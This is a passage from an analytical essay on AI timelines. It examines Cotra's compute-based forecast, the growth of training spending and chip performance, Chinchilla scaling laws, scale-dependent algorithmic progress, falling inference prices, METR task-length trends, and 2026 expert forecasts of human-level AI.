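Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition models. They found that matching AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, an improvement of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not measure how they were doing on a system that nobody had built. Later research found that estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

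Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong parts. Her model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for rates that nobody knew well.

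In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was good and one number was wrong. That may be true, but the only evidence so far is that the corrected model agrees with what many people now expect, and they could be wrong.

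### Why training compute grew faster than chips improved

Before about 2010, the computing power used to train AI models doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Afterwards it doubled about every six months, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Growth sped up because companies bought more chips, not because chips began to improve three times as fast. Companies had a reason to buy more because researchers had discovered that neural networks kept getting better as they grew.

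In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Toronto, trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Meta later used about 80 million times as much computing to train LLaMa-3.1-405B. It used 8,000 times as many chips and ran them for about 15 times as long, which means each chip was about 700 times as fast. But each chip cost perhaps fifty times as much as one of Krizhevsky's cards, so a dollar spent on chips bought only about 14 times as much speed. Nearly all the rest of the increase in computing came from spending more.

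Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has been growing 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the measured fivefold growth. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms. Spending accounts for 76% (log 3.5 ÷ log 5.2) and price-performance for the other 24%.

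Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to divide the growth among the number of chips, the length of training and the performance of each chip. It left out a fourth factor, the share of their chips' rated speed that companies achieved, because only 22 models had suitable data. For those models, the share rose about 1.1-fold a year, enough to explain perhaps 7% of the growth.

Growth from spending is harder to extrapolate than growth from better chips, because the money must eventually run out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 summary, put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If fourfold growth continued, Anthropic would be spending about $640 billion a year after two more years and $2.6 trillion a year after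 three.

Investment by the whole industry is approaching $1 trillion a year. Leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the industry for a while by using a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast manufacturers produce chips. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch AI estimate that world computing capacity doubles every seven months. This growth also depends on rising investment.

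If spending stopped growing and companies trained models for no longer than they do now, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. The increase that now takes one year would take four. A forecaster who extrapolates the fivefold trend is therefore predicting investors' behaviour as much as engineers' success. Turing's and Moravec's forecasts depended much less on what investors would do.

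### Scaling laws

Forecasters need something like Thompson's measurement for chess to connect computing with ability. The nearest equivalent for language models is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that error fell smoothly as computing grew by a factor of more than a million. Each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by about 11% if they divided it well between a larger model and more text.

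Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) refined this at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, in the training text. *L* is the model's error. For each token in a text, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have an error of zero, but people do not write predictably, so the formula has a minimum of 1.69. Training takes about 6*ND* operations.

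The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it an error of 1.94, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Ten times the computing, split evenly between model size and training text, would lower the error to 1.87 and raise the probability to 15.5%. Unlimited computing would raise it only to about 18%.

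DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training it took almost as much computing, yet the formula gives it a higher error of 1.99, and it did worse on most tests. Companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting this improved results without better hardware, so it counts as algorithmic progress.

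The overall pattern is more certain than the exact numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the data and found the same pattern, but the published formula matched the data poorly, and they estimated the minimum at 1.82.

#### From error to ability

A scaling law is not enough to predict when a model will be able to do a particular job. A forecaster must also predict how much computing people will buy and when, and must know how low the model's error has to be for that job.

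A small change in a model's error can change its ability greatly or not at all. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Smooth progress on each step would look like a sudden jump to anyone who tested only the whole task. A forecaster who knew the error but not the number of steps could not have predicted when the jump would come.

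Abilities also change when training compute does not, as when a persona made GPT-4.5 far more convincing in the imitation game.

Still, laboratories can predict some abilities. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it accurately forecast the model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were about one company's next model, and smaller models could already solve some of the problems. These forecasts are much more like the extrapolations of chess ratings than a prediction of human-level AI, for which no similar series of measurements exists.

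### Do better methods depend on more computing?

Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year suggests that methods and computing are separate sources of progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much computing each had saved. The combined saving was less than tenfold, and innovations they had not tested seemed to add less than another tenfold.

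Most of the missing improvement appeared only in larger models. The biggest change of the period was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The team found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used. By extending this pattern to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

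Suppose a new method halves the computing needed for a model trained with 10^18 operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. At 10^24 operations, the method reduces the computing needed by a factor of 128. Someone comparing old and new models would credit that whole gain to the method, although it would have been only a factor of two if computers had been limited to 10^18 operations.

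*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also suggests that scale is important. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the best models, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Among weaker models, methods mattered much more, and some companies could reach a given level of performance with far less compute than others.

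Such comparisons can misjudge how much computing contributed. They will overstate its contribution if the laboratories with the best methods also tend to use the most computing, and understate it if good methods are more common in small models. Experiments like those of Gundlach's team avoid this problem, but they depend on extrapolating from small models to large ones.

If much algorithmic progress does depend on scale, it is a mistake to model it as a steady gain separate from growth in computing power, as Cotra's model and similar ones do. A slowdown in spending on computing would also slow algorithmic progress. Neither McCarthy nor Moravec would be clearly right in their old argument, since the transformer was a new idea whose value depended on large computers.

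### How much of the fall in price comes from hardware?

Prices give another way to separate hardware's contribution to AI progress from everything else's. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer one matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

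Chips gave 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Hardware's share of the fall is therefore

log 1.49 ÷ log 13 = 0.173 ÷ 1.114 = 0.16

or about 16%. If nothing but chips had improved, a question that cost $1 would have cost 67 cents a year later. It actually cost about 8 cents, so everything else together cut the price by a further factor of 8.7.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of how fast prices fall. The table divides the same hardware improvement by several such estimates.

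| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 16% |
| Roodman and Bye, when models first reach a score | 75-fold | 9% |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 26% |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 17% |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 25% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 55% |

Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall fastest at first because a company with a new ability can briefly charge extra for it. That part of the fall comes from competition rather than better methods. This matters less for *The Price of Progress*, because many firms can sell the openly available models it covers. It estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Some of that progress probably also depends on hardware, because companies often improve small, cheap models by training them on the output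 of large, expensive ones.

The lowest estimate in the table comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), which collected 21,024 sellers' prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's quality from its test scores. At constant quality, prices fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, or 0.73 log points. Tracking each model's posted price instead, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a fall of only 0.10 log points.

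Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models produce many more tokens before they answer, which cancelled out the lower price of each token. A difference in which models are counted may explain some of the disagreement, since Roodman and Bye's measure uses the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while many customers buy newer models that do more work per question.

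Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of tests. Models may have seen some test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Leaving out the suspect tests barely affected the ranking of the models, but it changed the yearly figure by 0.49 log points, or two thirds of its size. Determining whether hardware accounts for a tenth or half of the fall in price will require better measures of ability.

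The figure for hardware may also be too low. How fast a chip can run a large model depends on its arithmetic speed and on how quickly it can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If chips' value for money improved by the same extra factor of 1.8, hardware would account for 38% of the 13-fold fall instead of 16%, which is still less than half.

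### Task length and the pace of hardware

Test scores have no natural unit, so their growth is hard to compare with that of hardware. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

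The table sets this beside the other rates.

| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 21 months |
| Algorithmic progress in training | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Length of task completed half the time | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

Task length doubles almost six times for every doubling of chip performance per dollar, but only about 1.4 times for every doubling of training compute. It has been growing almost as fast as effective compute, at 10-fold a year compared with 10.7-fold. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the figure for effective compute covers 2020 to 2025 and METR's new rate for task length is more recent.

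AI ability and training compute both rose throughout the seven years from 2019, but the relation between them did not stay constant. METR's first study, published in March 2025, found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The pace began to increase in about 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and the doubling time fell to 3.6 months. Growth in training compute did not speed up nearly enough to account for this change.

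A forecaster can extend the trend in task length directly, as one could extend the trend in handicap stones in Go. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes 6.2 doublings. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach 2,000 hours in late 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2030, and if task length doubled only as often as chip performance per dollar, they would reach it in 2037. The forecast date therefore depends more on the choice of rate than on the exact starting point.

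Even a correct forecast of task length would not show when AI will reach human level. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, whereas a year of ordinary work includes deciding what to do and dealing with other people. A 50% success rate would also be too low for most jobs.

### Forecasts of human-level AI in 2026

The heads of leading laboratories now give dates only a few years away. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a model that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to discover general relativity. Most people could not pass this test, so his standard is closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal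 AGI.

Other forecasters expect it much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

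The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A machine could do what most people typically do and still do worse than a very good tax lawyer or film editor, and the institute's milestone is not met if the machine does worse in even one occupation. But Legg expected full AGI within three to six years of minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s. That leaves a gap of about fifteen years, so the two sides also disagree about how fast machines will improve.

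Recent results favour those who expect fast progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast, made in March 2025 by extending existing trends to the end of 2026, also underestimated progress.

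That is a reason to doubt the later medians, but 18 months is a short period, and most of what people could score in it was performance on tests. Forecasters could underestimate progress on tests and still be right about how long machines will take to master every profession. Simon and Newell overestimated progress in 1957 because they extrapolated from a few well-defined problems.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended tasks. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, and a model can practise on millions of such problems, but nobody can check a business strategy or a piece of historical research that way. They also think that how soon AI has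 its main effects will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly.

A small test of this view comes from Epoch AI, which in November 2026 gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though the six included the two models with the highest scores on its index of abilities. But METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may last only a few years.

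Repeating such tests each year would help decide between these forecasts. If models' scores on open-ended work rise about as quickly as the length of the software tasks they can finish, the medians of 2047 and 2050 are probably much too late. If the scores stay low while training compute grows another 25-fold over two years, more computing power is improving models mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the dates Legg and Hassabis gave are likely too early.
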